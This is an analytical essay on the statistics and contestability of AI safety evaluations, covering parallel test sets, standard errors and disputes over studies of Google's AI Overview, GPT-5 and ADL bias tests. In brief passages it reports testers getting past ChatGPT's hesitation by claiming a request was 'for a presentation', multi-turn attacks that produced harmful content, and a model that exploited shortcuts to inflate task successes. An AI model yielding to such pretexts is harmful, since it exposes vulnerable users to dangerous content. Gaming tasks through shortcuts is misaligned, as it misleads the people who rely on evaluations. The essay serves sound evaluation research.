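A parallel test, which uses new prompts written to the same specification, is hard to classify under ISO 5725 because the standard suits laboratories that measure, for example, the sulphur in a fuel sample. In a chatbot test, the chatbot corresponds to the fuel and the prompts are part of the method. Reproducibility under ISO 5725 requires the same method, so a parallel test does not qualify if the method consists of the exact prompts, but it could if the method is the specification and writing prompts is one step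 in it. Readers therefore learn little from the word "reproducible" unless the evaluator also states who repeated the test and which items they used.

Repeats and outside reruns need the original items. A parallel test needs only the specification, and it also tests more directly what a rating is meant to convey. When the institute rated Google Search an "unacceptable risk", it was warning parents that the product responds badly to the kinds of messages in the test. Hardly any child will type one of the 2,624 test messages word for word. An outside rerun could confirm how AI Overview answers the institute's 214 crisis disclosures, but not that it would do as badly on another 214.

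The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in its statistical report AI 800-3 (2026), which separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its "generalized accuracy" on all questions of that kind. The same score can estimate either, but with different margins of error. Developers rely on the wider claim too. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation tests whether a model did the right thing given a specific input, and the company calls a model safer than its predecessor when it scores better on a set of such evaluations. That comparison is useful only if the model is also safer on inputs outside the set.

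A parallel test cannot confirm what a system said on a particular occasion. If Google denied that AI Overview had told a tester that feeling better after vomiting was normal, new prompts would not settle whether it had, though a saved record might. A parallel test also repeats any faults in its specification. If the specification calls for messages more cryptic than teenagers really send, an independent team will write cryptic messages too, and both sets will produce the same misleading score.

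### Why two careful tests can differ

Two careful teams will rarely get the same percentage, partly because they have written different items. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs report that rewording a request without changing its meaning can make an AI agent fail.

The same item can also get different answers. Models generate text partly at random, and setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of the variation. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the ten government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes some of the remaining variation to how providers batch requests. In a consumer app, the tester usually cannot set the temperature.

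Developers also change their products without announcing it. A test that runs from May 19 to July 1 on a product that changes weekly measures a mixture of about six versions. If testers send all the suicide prompts in the first week and the eating disorder prompts in the last week, an update in between can look like a difference between the two subjects. Sending the items in random order over the whole period prevents this.

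Account type and region also affect results. ISO 5725 adds the variance between laboratories to the variance within one. Suppose teams' results differ with a standard deviation of 3 points because they use different accounts, locations and graders. A score with a standard error of 3.4 points from other causes then has a total standard error of √(3.4² + 3²), or about 4.5 points. Adding more prompts would reduce the 3.4 points but not the 3 points that come from differences between teams.

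To measure the difference between teams, several teams have to run the same items in the same week. The International Network could do this, since its members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. But if each team tested only from its own country, nobody could separate the effect of the team from the effect of the region, so each team would need to test from at least two regions.

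The grader is the last source of variation, and an important one when the pass mark is high. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers. A flawless product would score 95%, which only just meets the institute's threshold. A product that answers 97% of messages well would score about 92% and miss it. To apply a 95% threshold fairly, an evaluator needs a grader that makes far fewer mistakes.

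High agreement between graders can also mislead, because two graders who each passed 95% of answers at random would still agree on 90.5% of them. Evaluators should therefore report how often graders agree on the failures, or use Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Torney concedes that even a thorough-looking grading rule may be one team's judgement calls, "untested against anyone else's".

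### Standard errors with repeated runs

More runs of each item and more items both reduce the chance error, but not equally. Each item has some probability of getting a suitable answer, perhaps 100% for a plain message and 30% for an indirect one. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between items. Let W be the variance between runs of a single item, averaged over all items. If the evaluator sends n items r times each, the standard error of the overall score is

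√(B/n + W/(nr)).

The first term is the variation due to which items the evaluator happened to write, and the second is the variation due to which answers the model happened to give. The first term does not apply to a claim about only these n items. With one run per item, the formula reduces to the standard √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the overall share of suitable answers, because B + W = p(1 − p).

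If B and W are equal, the standard errors for AI Overview's 58% on 214 disclosures are as follows.

| Runs per item | Standard error for these 214 items | Standard error for all items of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 points |

Repeating items therefore makes an outside rerun much more precise but adds little precision to the wider claim. Sending 214 items five times each takes 1,070 messages. If the evaluator used those messages to send 1,070 different items once each, the standard error for the wider claim would be 1.5 points instead of 2.6.

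Repeating a test is still the only way to learn how consistent a product is. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail differently. One fails on the same tasks every time, so engineers can find the fault, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. NIST fits a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to separate these two kinds of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

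The formula assumes the items are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 214 disclosures came in groups of about five variations on one idea, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within a group. The variance would then be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 5.0 points. An evaluator that writes variations should report how many separate ideas its items cover.

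Categories with few items need a different method. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which holds that averages of many results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, warns that with fewer than a few hundred items, these error bars usually make results look much more certain than they are. If AI Mode's 96% on suicide came from 48 good answers out of 50, the usual 95% interval would run from 91% to an impossible 101%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, would run from 87% to 99%, so this result would not show that AI Mode is above the 95% threshold.

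*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives a similar example in which 83 correct answers out of 100 give an interval from 74% to 89%. It describes this as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. This is slightly too optimistic, because the second score also varies by chance. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times that of either score alone, so the score on a second set of 100 questions would fall in that range only about five times in six. Someone who took the interval literally would wrongly call about one in six honest evaluators' results irreproducible.

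### What a failed rerun shows

Suppose a product gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt in 10% of runs. A developer that reruns the prompt once will miss the failure 90% of the time, and one that reruns it ten times will still miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 reruns to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A 10% failure rate is serious if millions of children use the product, yet an engineer who tries the prompt a few times may sincerely report that the failure doesn't happen.

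A test's failure rate can be reproducible even when most of the individual failures are not. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts in 10% of runs. An evaluator who sends each prompt once will record about 100 failures. If the developer reruns only those 100 prompts, it will see about ten failures and may announce that it could not reproduce 90% of the findings. If it reran all 1,000, it would find about 100 failures again, mostly on different prompts.

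A developer that wants to dispute a percentage should rerun every item or a random sample, not only the ones that failed. Google could hardly have done this in July because it did not have the full set of items. It could at most test whether particular answers recurred.

A rerun that doesn't reproduce the original failures is still some evidence, and how much depends on B. With AI Overview's 58% and B equal to W, about 71% of the failed prompts would fail again in a single rerun of an unchanged product. If Google had rerun a hundred of those prompts and only twenty had failed again, chance would be a poor explanation. The product might have changed, Google might have used a different kind of account or a more lenient grader, or the institute's records might be wrong. Nobody could rule out a change in the product without knowing the date of the rerun.

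Evaluators should meet the same standard when they quote an alarming answer. A reader who sees one bad answer can't tell whether it came up in the only run or in one run out of twenty. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, often tests a scenario only once. Testing once is a reasonable way to look for faults, but it provides little evidence of how often they occur.

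### Building a parallel set

A specification is detailed enough when two teams can work from it separately and produce tests of about equal difficulty. "Write messages about suicide" is too vague. A usable entry might call for twelve test items, each a single message of under 25 words in which a 15-year-old hints at suicidal intent without naming it, and specify that a good answer must include a hotline or a medical referral.

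The cheapest way to get two matching sets is to write twice as many items as needed and divide them at random within each category. The halves then differ only by chance, so the evaluator can use one now and keep the other for next year. But if the writers all share an odd idea of how teenagers talk, both halves will contain it. An independently written set tests for this. It involves five steps:

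1. A second team receives the specification and a few sample items, but not the scored items.
2. It writes the same number of items for each category.
3. Clinicians who do not know which team wrote an item judge whether it calls for a referral. The teams drop items on which the clinicians disagree before anyone sees the product's answers.
4. Testers send both sets in the same weeks, in mixed order, from the same kinds of account.
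5. Graders mark the answers without knowing which set they belong to.

The two teams must also decide beforehand how close the scores have to be. Otherwise each side can choose a margin that suits it after seeing the results. Under preregistration, which the International Network describes as best practice, evaluators agree on the experiments and even draft the report before they start work on the model.

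An equivalence test assumes that the two scores differ by at least the margin unless the data show otherwise. The teams calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the scores, and declare agreement only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring agreement at or below 5%. A common mistake is to test whether the scores differ significantly and treat a negative result as agreement. By that standard, a tiny test would nearly always show agreement, because it has too little data to detect most differences.

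Suppose the original 214 disclosures score 58% and a parallel set of 214 scores 61%. The difference is three points, with an interval from about −5 to +11. The scores look close, but the interval extends past ten points, so the teams have not shown agreement within a ten-point margin. If the sets really are equally hard, the teams need about 420 items in each set for an 80% chance of confirming agreement within ten points, and about 1,670 in each for five points. The institute's whole July test had 2,624 interactions, so a ten-point margin is probably the narrowest it could achieve for one category of this kind.

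A ten-point margin is too wide to check AI Mode's 96% on suicide, but narrow enough for AI Overview's 58% on crisis disclosures. An outsider who only wants to check that AI Overview misses the threshold needs far fewer items. A product that handles 95% of disclosures well would fail five or more out of 30 less than 2% of the time, while AI Overview would almost certainly do so if it really fails 42%. A university could write 30 new messages from the institute's specification and check this part of the finding in an afternoon, without seeing the originals.

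If the interval lies entirely outside the margin, the teams still have to find the cause. Since they tested both sets at the same time, a change in the product cannot explain the gap unless the developer had already patched the original prompts. If it had, the original set should now score higher than it did the first time, while the new set stays low. A gap in a single category suggests that the specification for that category is too loose. If none of these explanations fits, one team may have written unusual items, and a third set would show which team did. Until the cause is found, the evaluator should say that its percentage describes only its own items and should not base a rating on it, unless both sets lead to the same rating.

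### Test accounts or the API

How much of this an evaluator can do depends on whether they test through consumer accounts or an API. With an API, software can send each item ten times overnight at a fixed temperature, often to a named version of the model, and an outsider can copy the setup exactly. API results are therefore easier to reproduce, but the system tested may differ from the one children use.

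The software around a model can greatly change its score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test in which performance improved by up to 59% when UK AISI gave models ten times as much text to work with. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding tool, because users are likely to work through it. The institute uses consumer accounts for the same reason.

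Torney asks how anyone knows that a test account or an invented user scripted over an API behaves as a real teenager would. The institute has begun working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to find out which methods work. Sign-up procedures and limits on automated traffic also slow the testing of consumer products.

Sending 214 disclosures ten times each to both Google features would take 4,280 messages, far more than the whole July test. A sensible compromise is to send every item once, then send a random 40 of them nine more times each. That adds 360 messages per feature and gives a fair estimate of W. Measuring W through the API would be easier, but the product's filters could make its answers more or less consistent than the API's.

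API tests are better suited to deciding where to look. AISI describes a tiered system that starts with automated tests, which take a few days to run, and follows up concerning results with more intensive work by people. The institute could screen thousands of messages this way and reserve its accounts for subjects where the model does poorly. But a model that does well alone can still be part of an unsafe product, so the institute would also have to test some subjects that the screening cleared.

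### Records of a changing product

Nobody can rerun last month's version of a live product, so reviewers have to rely on records of the original test. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and the grader's judgements, together with the model version, the provider and all settings. On a consumer account, the tester often can't see the model version. The best substitute is a time-stamped transcript that also records the account's age setting, the location and the app or browser version. It should include an image of the whole screen, because whether an answer passes may depend on a crisis box shown beside it.

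The test changes too. The International Network recommends giving evaluations version numbers and changing the first digit when the design changes significantly. If the institute's test became stricter between its two ratings of Gemini for teenagers, parents could have seen from a new version number that the difference in ratings didn't necessarily mean the product had become less safe. Better still, an evaluator can run the old and new tests on the same product. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, did something similar when it expanded its tasks and moved to new software. According to OpenAI, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

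To detect updates during a test, the evaluator can send the same small set of items at the start and end. Sending fifty items once each time is not enough, because the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about seven points if B and W are as in the earlier example. Sending each item ten times on both occasions reduces this to about two points, but takes 1,000 messages. The developer could provide better information with almost no effort by publishing a dated log of every change to the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters. With such a log, Google could have shown which of the institute's findings came before its fixes.

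### What to publish in place of the items

An outside team needs more than the headline percentages to run a parallel test. An evaluator can publish all of the following while keeping its scored items private.

| What to publish | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Test specification and item-writing rules | Write a parallel set, or argue that the test covers the wrong things |
| Sample items | Check that they have understood the rules |
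| Grader instructions and agreement rates | Grade new answers in the same way and estimate grading errors |
| Account types, ages, regions and product settings | Test the same product under the same conditions |
| Dates | Compare the results with known changes to the product |
| Runs per item | Calculate the standard error and judge a failed rerun |
| Results by category, with counts | Find out where two tests disagree |

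The samples have to be typical. An evaluator that picks its most striking examples will mislead a second team about how hard the items should be. It is better to draw the samples at random from the full collection before testing begins, and to leave them out of the score.

Publishing the specification lets developers generate thousands of practice messages from it. This does little harm if the specification covers every kind of crisis message. But if it requires every indirect message to mention giving away possessions, the product may learn to react only to that sign.

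An evaluator can also publish a result for every item under a code number, with the item's category, account type, date and verdict but not its text. Outsiders could then calculate B and W themselves. The table should give dates but not exact times, because a developer could match exact times to its own traffic and recover the prompts.

Current guidance supports most of this list, although much of that guidance concerns a different kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on tests that software runs and grades. According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers want NIST to make transcripts a condition for any meaningful safety evaluation of AI agents. But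 a transcript contains the prompt, so an evaluator with private items can publish transcripts only for its sample items and retired items.

ISED deals with that conflict most directly. It proposes publishing as much as possible by default, but holding back part of every test set and giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. When items are too sensitive to publish, it asks evaluators to describe how they made and validated them and possibly to provide artificial examples. It also considers members of the International Network well suited to keeping hidden sets and running tests with them.

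OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim that a test supports, describe its tasks, and specify the system, its settings and the effort spent. It also asks them to report how they checked for distortions in the results. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about six hours after discarding successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. OpenAI prefers private or newly written tasks where possible, although as a developer it might want to see them itself.

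OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave rather than what it can do. The International Network's guidance excludes tests of propensities and of safeguards. Testing whether AI Overview offers a hotline to a suicidal child involves both. Anthropic comes closer to the institute's work because it defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its separate guidance for a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks researchers to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. An evaluator that followed this advice would also publish how often a product treats harmless messages as emergencies, the error Google warned about.

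The most practical model for the institute may be STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets and nothing for the rest. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports that predate its publication.

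Scored this way against the table above, the institute's July report would get full points for its dates and its account settings. It would get half a point for sample items, because its twenty or so examples may not be typical, and half a point for results by category, because some counts are missing. It would get no points for grader instructions, which the institute could publish now without revealing any prompts.

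## Which objections can be answered without revealing the questions

In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested four language models for bias against Jews and Israel. An appendix to ADL's *Generating Hate* lists all 86 statements that the models had to judge, so the finding is transparent, meaning that outsiders can see how the evaluator reached it. But it was hardly contestable. Meta and Google took their objections to reporters, but only ADL, the party they were criticising, could change a score.

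A test with secret items can be more contestable than this one if the evaluator hears the developer's evidence and lets someone independent correct the rating. Whether the developer can contest a finding is a separate question from whether it accepts the finding. Google conceded in 2025 that some of Gemini's responses to teenagers weren't working as intended, but a company may concede a point to end bad press, or keep rejecting a finding that it has had every chance to refute. A developer's acceptance or rejection is therefore only weak evidence of whether a finding is right.

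Whether secret items prevent a challenge depends on what the developer is objecting to.

| Objection | Evidence that would settle it | Items the developer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong product, version or settings | Access route, version, account type and dates | None |
| Too little data | Number of items, runs per item, results by category | None |
| Unrepresentative prompts | Test specification, results by type of prompt, figures on real use | A few typical ones |
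| Defective items | Failures that experts confirm as fair | A few, or all if the result is close to the threshold |
| Wrong grading | Grading rules, agreement between graders, a sample of marked answers | A few, or all if the result is close to the threshold |
| Selective reporting | Items and plan fixed before the test, and a count of all runs | None |
| Conflict of interest | Funders, contracts, and who chose and marked the items | None |

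A developer who objects to selective reporting needs proof that the evaluator left nothing out. A commitment published before the test can help provide that proof without revealing the items. Evaluators may also have conflicts of interest, as do developers who dispute a bad rating. An evaluator's conflict is a reason to look harder at a finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

### OpenAI and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

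The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful online content, published *The Illusion of AI Safety* in October 2025. Its researchers sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. According to Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, they judged 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) harmful. When the researchers asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, GPT-5 wrote one and GPT-4o refused. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said OpenAI had promised greater safety but delivered more potential harm.

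OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API rather than ChatGPT, which has additional safeguards. It also said the study missed improvements made in early October, including an updated model, automatic routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls.

The objection about the API is good if the finding is about ChatGPT. CCDH seems to have presented it that way, since MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's statement as a claim about GPT-5 "integrated into ChatGPT". The objection would not have undermined a narrower claim about GPT-5 as other companies receive it.

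Google made a similar distinction between products after Gemma, a model it offers to developers, invented a criminal accusation against Senator Marsha Blackburn. Her office rejected the distinction in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) because others repackage such models on platforms that Google doesn't control. It added that Gemini did not invent anything when asked the same question. Google is right that a test of one system cannot stand in for a test of the other, but a fault in Gemma still matters, as the senator argued.

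CCDH could answer the API objection without showing OpenAI any of its 120 prompts. It would have to send them through both the API and the consumer product in the same week and publish both percentages. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) used this design for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and treated the difference in results between each consumer product and its API as the safety the product adds. Of the 420 multi-turn attacks in that audit, 145 ended with the system producing the harmful content in full. The overall rate of 35% combines systems that nearly always refused with others that did much worse, so a developer would learn more from the figures for its own product.

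Evaluators can also publish their settings as code that others can run. Most FrontierMath problems are private, but Epoch AI releases the benchmark's task definitions, which are very close to the code it uses.

CCDH did have some evidence about ChatGPT itself. On 16 September 2025, its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, mainly to find out whether OpenAI acts on reports of harmful answers. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes answers that included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets, so ChatGPT's safeguards clearly did not stop all such content. But the researchers selected the 20 most harmful responses, so the test gives no failure rate to compare with the 53%. They also ran it 17 days before OpenAI's update of 3 October, so it can't be used to answer the objection about later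 safeguards.

OpenAI published its own figures on that objection in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on private prompts, using AI models as graders. The figures are the shares of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Subject of OpenAI's test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
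| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The most impressive gains are on subjects that CCDH did not test. On self-harm, which it did test, failure rates fell by a little under half. If CCDH's 63 harmful answers fell in the same proportion, about 35 would remain, so the update probably reduced the problem without eliminating it. The jump from 27% to 93% may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which makes an older model look worse. OpenAI published none of the prompts, so its defence is no easier to check than a private evaluator's finding.

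### Comparing two models on the same prompts

OpenAI's reported reply left out the objection that does most damage to CCDH's comparison, which is that 120 prompts may be too few to show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4o. If CCDH had given each model its own random sample of prompts, the usual test would divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (0.525 − 0.433) / √(2 × 0.479 × 0.521 / 120) ≈ 1.4

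Here 0.479 is the share of all 240 answers that were harmful. Two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15), so the difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

But CCDH gave both models the same prompts, and that calls for a paired test. A prompt that both models handled badly, or both handled well, is no evidence about which is worse. Only the prompts on which they differed count. Let b be the number on which only GPT-5's answer was harmful, and c the number on which only GPT-4o's was. The totals of 63 and 52 require b − c = 11. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no results, then gives

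z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 11 / √(b + c).

The fewer prompts the models differed on, the stronger the evidence against GPT-5. The published totals allow anything from 11 such prompts to 115.

| Only GPT-5 harmful (b) | Only GPT-4o harmful (c) | Prompts on which they differed | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 3.3 | 0.001 |
| 21 | 10 | 31 | 2.0 | 0.048 |
| 36 | 25 | 61 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 63 | 52 | 115 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

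Without a continuity correction (an adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers), the difference is significant at 5% only if the models differed on at most 31 prompts. With an exact calculation, the limit is 25. The row with 61 prompts matches the result for independent samples because two models with unrelated answers would differ on roughly that many. Models from one company probably agree more often than that, but nobody can tell from the totals whether they agree often enough for the difference to be significant.

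CCDH could settle this objection by publishing the number of prompts on which the models differed. That number would not help an engineer patch the prompts.

Even if the comparison failed, the result for GPT-5 alone would still hold. With 63 harmful answers out of 120, a 95% interval runs from about 44% to 61%, so "about half of prompts like these" is a fair description, while "worse than its predecessor" is unproven. CCDH also reported that GPT-5 encouraged further conversation in 99% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4o, a difference too large to be due to chance however the answers are paired. Quinn put the 99% figure in the headline of *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. OpenAI could still ask what counts as encouragement, since an offer to help find a counsellor also invites a reply. CCDH could answer by publishing its grading rule.

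### Meta, Google and the Anti-Defamation League

In ADL's March 2025 test, researchers gave four models statements, such as a claim that Jews in business favour other Jews when hiring, and told them to reply with one of four letters, which stood for answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In some versions, the user first gave a name that suggested a Jewish, Arab or Anglo-American background. The researchers converted the letters into scores from 1 to 4, with higher scores for less bias, and collected 8,600 responses from each model. Meta's Llama did worst and Google's Gemini did best, though ADL found all four concerning.

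In Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews*, Meta said that ADL had used an older model and that people usually ask open-ended questions instead of choosing from a list. Google objected that ADL had tested the developer version of Gemini, not the consumer product. Fox Business' *ADL issues 'urgent call' alleging anti-Israel bias* identifies the models as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3-8B, which is enough to check the objections about versions. Neither company's reported reply mentions any of the 86 statements.

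Meta's objection to the multiple-choice format is partly valid for the absolute scores, but weaker for comparisons between items in the test. ADL asked the models whether the US government was behind 9/11, and in a separate item whether "the Jews" were. Every model except GPT did worse on the version about Jews. Both items had the same four options, so the format alone can't explain the difference.

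A developer could have raised a better objection to the format after seeing one sample question. The instruction begins "What is the most likely answer to the following question", which a model could take as a request to predict what people would say rather than to judge whether the statement is true. If that is a fault, all 86 items share it.

Critics also don't need to see the test items to challenge how ADL handled refusals. ADL left them out of its averages, but Llama declined to give a usable answer 26% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini. Suppose a model averages 3.0 on the statements it answers and refuses 26% of the whole set. Its average rises to 3.26 if refusals get full marks and falls to 2.48 if they get the lowest mark. ADL discusses both views of refusals and could have published the scores under each.

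In January 2026 ADL released a new test, which ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) calls an AI Index. Much of its method was different.

| | March 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four | Six, with DeepSeek and xAI's Grok added |
| Size | 34,400 responses | More than 25,000 chats |
| Subjects | 86 statements in six categories | 37 subcategories |
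| Format | Choice of four levels of agreement | Survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images |
| Refusals | Left out of the average | Higher score if the model explained its refusal |

The scoring of refusals comes from JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. In it, ADL's Daniel Kelley says the researchers wanted as broad a range of interactions as possible. The models were also newer, and Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 among them.

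These changes meet both of Meta's objections, though ADL may not have made them for that reason. ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) had already described the earlier study as the first stage of a broader examination. Google's objection is harder to judge because the announcement of the index names the models but doesn't state whether the testers used consumer apps or APIs.

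Meta was right that the format matters, but the broader test did not help its case. On average, the models did best on the survey questions and worst when summarising documents. Grok passed most of the survey items, but scored zero on 5 of its 15 tests and finished last with 21 out of 100. Meta's Llama scored 31. Gemini, the least biased model in 2025, came fourth with 49. The models, subjects and scoring had also changed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the format affected the rankings.

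A developer learns less from the number of chats than from the number of distinct prompts. ADL's next study, which compared answers in English and Persian during the 2026 war with Iran, collected 800 responses from four chatbots but used only eight prompts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026). Eight prompts can be enough to show which language gets better answers. If a chatbot did better in English on all eight, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance would be under 1%. For seven out of eight, it would be 7%. ADL could publish the number of prompts on which each chatbot did better in English, but eight prompts are far too few to estimate how often Persian speakers get worse answers.

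### Faulty items and wrong marks

Objections to the items themselves are the hardest to answer in private, and developers have good reason to raise them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in well-known benchmarks, at rates from 2% in MMLU Math to 42% in GSM8K. Those benchmarks are public and many people had studied them, so a private evaluator can't assume that its own items are better.

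Still, a finding can hold even if many test items are faulty. AI Overview responded suitably to 58% of the institute's 214 crisis disclosures, against a threshold of 95%. A product that fails 11 of the 214 items can pass at most 203, or 94.9%. To show that AI Overview missed the threshold on this test, the institute would therefore need to produce only 11 failures that any reasonable clinician would accept as fair. The conclusion would stand even if Google successfully disputed every other failure.

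The argument would hold even if the institute had picked its 11 strongest cases, because the other 203 are already counted in Google's favor. But it depends on the institute having reported the total of 214 honestly, since it could otherwise have run a thousand prompts and dropped most of the good answers.

To support the wider claim that AI Overview would miss the threshold on other messages of this kind, the institute would need to reveal a few more failed prompts. A product that handles 95% of such messages well would fail 18 or more out of 214 less than 3% of the time. The institute printed about 18 prompts in its July report, though those covered many subjects and both features. It could have printed 18 of these failures instead without revealing more of its test.

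The same reasoning covers wrong grading if the evaluator shows the answers as well as the prompts. It does not work for a result close to the threshold. A product with 47 good answers out of 50 scores 94%, and one corrected mark would raise it to 96%. The developer can't know which item to dispute until someone has checked all three failures, and a rival trying to overturn a pass would need to check the 48 or so successes. So when a result is narrow, someone outside the evaluator has to see nearly all the prompts and answers.

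### When the prompts look contrived

Google called the institute's queries contrived and unlike real searches. That can be true of a good test, because evaluators write stress tests to provoke failures and show that they can happen. To estimate how often users encounter those failures, evaluators would need prompts in the proportions people actually send them. CCDH's 53% is therefore not an estimate of how often teenagers' conversations with GPT-5 go wrong, even when they are about self-harm.

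Developers also use stress tests. OpenAI deliberately made its new tests for the October update challenging, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It would be odd to accept this in OpenAI's tests but treat it as a defect in CCDH's work.

The objection succeeds when an evaluator uses a stress test to estimate how often failures happen, or when a failure takes more effort than any likely user would make. CCDH's researchers sometimes added "This is for a presentation" when ChatGPT hesitated, which a 13-year-old could easily think of. An elaborate attack that took a specialist two days would be less relevant to a parent, but still relevant to someone worried about determined criminals. Evaluators can, without printing the prompts, publish how many attempts each failure took, how long the conversations were and whether the testers used tricks such as claiming a purpose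 for the request.

ADL designed its 2026 index to reflect average users, not bad actors. For *The Safety Divide*, a separate study of open-source models, its researchers wrote prompts from the viewpoint of malicious actors. Adler's *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* mixes up the two tests by quoting the description of the malicious prompts when it describes the index. Google or Meta could fairly object to such a mistake, and ADL could correct it by publishing the two specifications side by side.

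The index's prompts may not be typical of what users ask. One of them asked models for talking points in support of an article that denied the Holocaust. Some users certainly make such requests, but only the developers know how many.

The frequency of failures depends on q, the share of all searches that disclose a crisis, and f, the share of those disclosures that the product mishandles. A million searches produce 1,000,000 × q × f failures, so if q were one in 10,000 and f were 42%, there would be 42 failures. The evaluator can estimate f. Google has the records to estimate q and could publish the estimate, so its complaint that the queries were unlike real searches is partly about evidence it holds itself.

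Sometimes the developer's figures on how real users phrase their statements couldn't change the verdict. AI Overview missed 29% of explicit statements of suicidal intent and about half of the indirect ones. If nine in ten real statements were explicit, the combined failure rate would be about 31%. If only one in ten were, it would be about 48%. No mixture brings the rate below 29%, which is far above the 5% that the institute allows. To contest the verdict, Google would have to show that the institute's explicit statements were unusual for explicit statements, and it could begin to make that case with a few typical samples.

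Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt makes this calculation possible. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this in its own test of political bias. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. A reader who thinks the charged prompts are unrealistic can ignore those results and still learn something from the rest.

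### Must the developer see every item?

A developer could accept all this and still insist on seeing the whole test. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. A challenge is fair only if the developer can raise any objection that might overturn the finding.
2. A fault in any single item might overturn the finding.
3. Only someone who has read an item can discover its faults.
4. Nobody except the developer can be trusted to look for them properly.
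5. Therefore no challenge is fair unless the developer sees every item.

Premise 1 is reasonable, because an evaluator that publishes a damaging rating should not be able to rule out in advance the objection that would overturn it. But the premise leaves open when the developer must be able to object, and that could be after the evaluator has retired its test items.

Premise 2 is false for most of the findings in these disputes. No single item could lift AI Overview from 58% to 95%, and 11 fair failures would be enough for it to miss the threshold, whatever its results on the other 203 items. The premise is true of a product that misses a threshold by one answer. It may also be true of CCDH's comparison, where a few changed verdicts could move the result across the 5% line.

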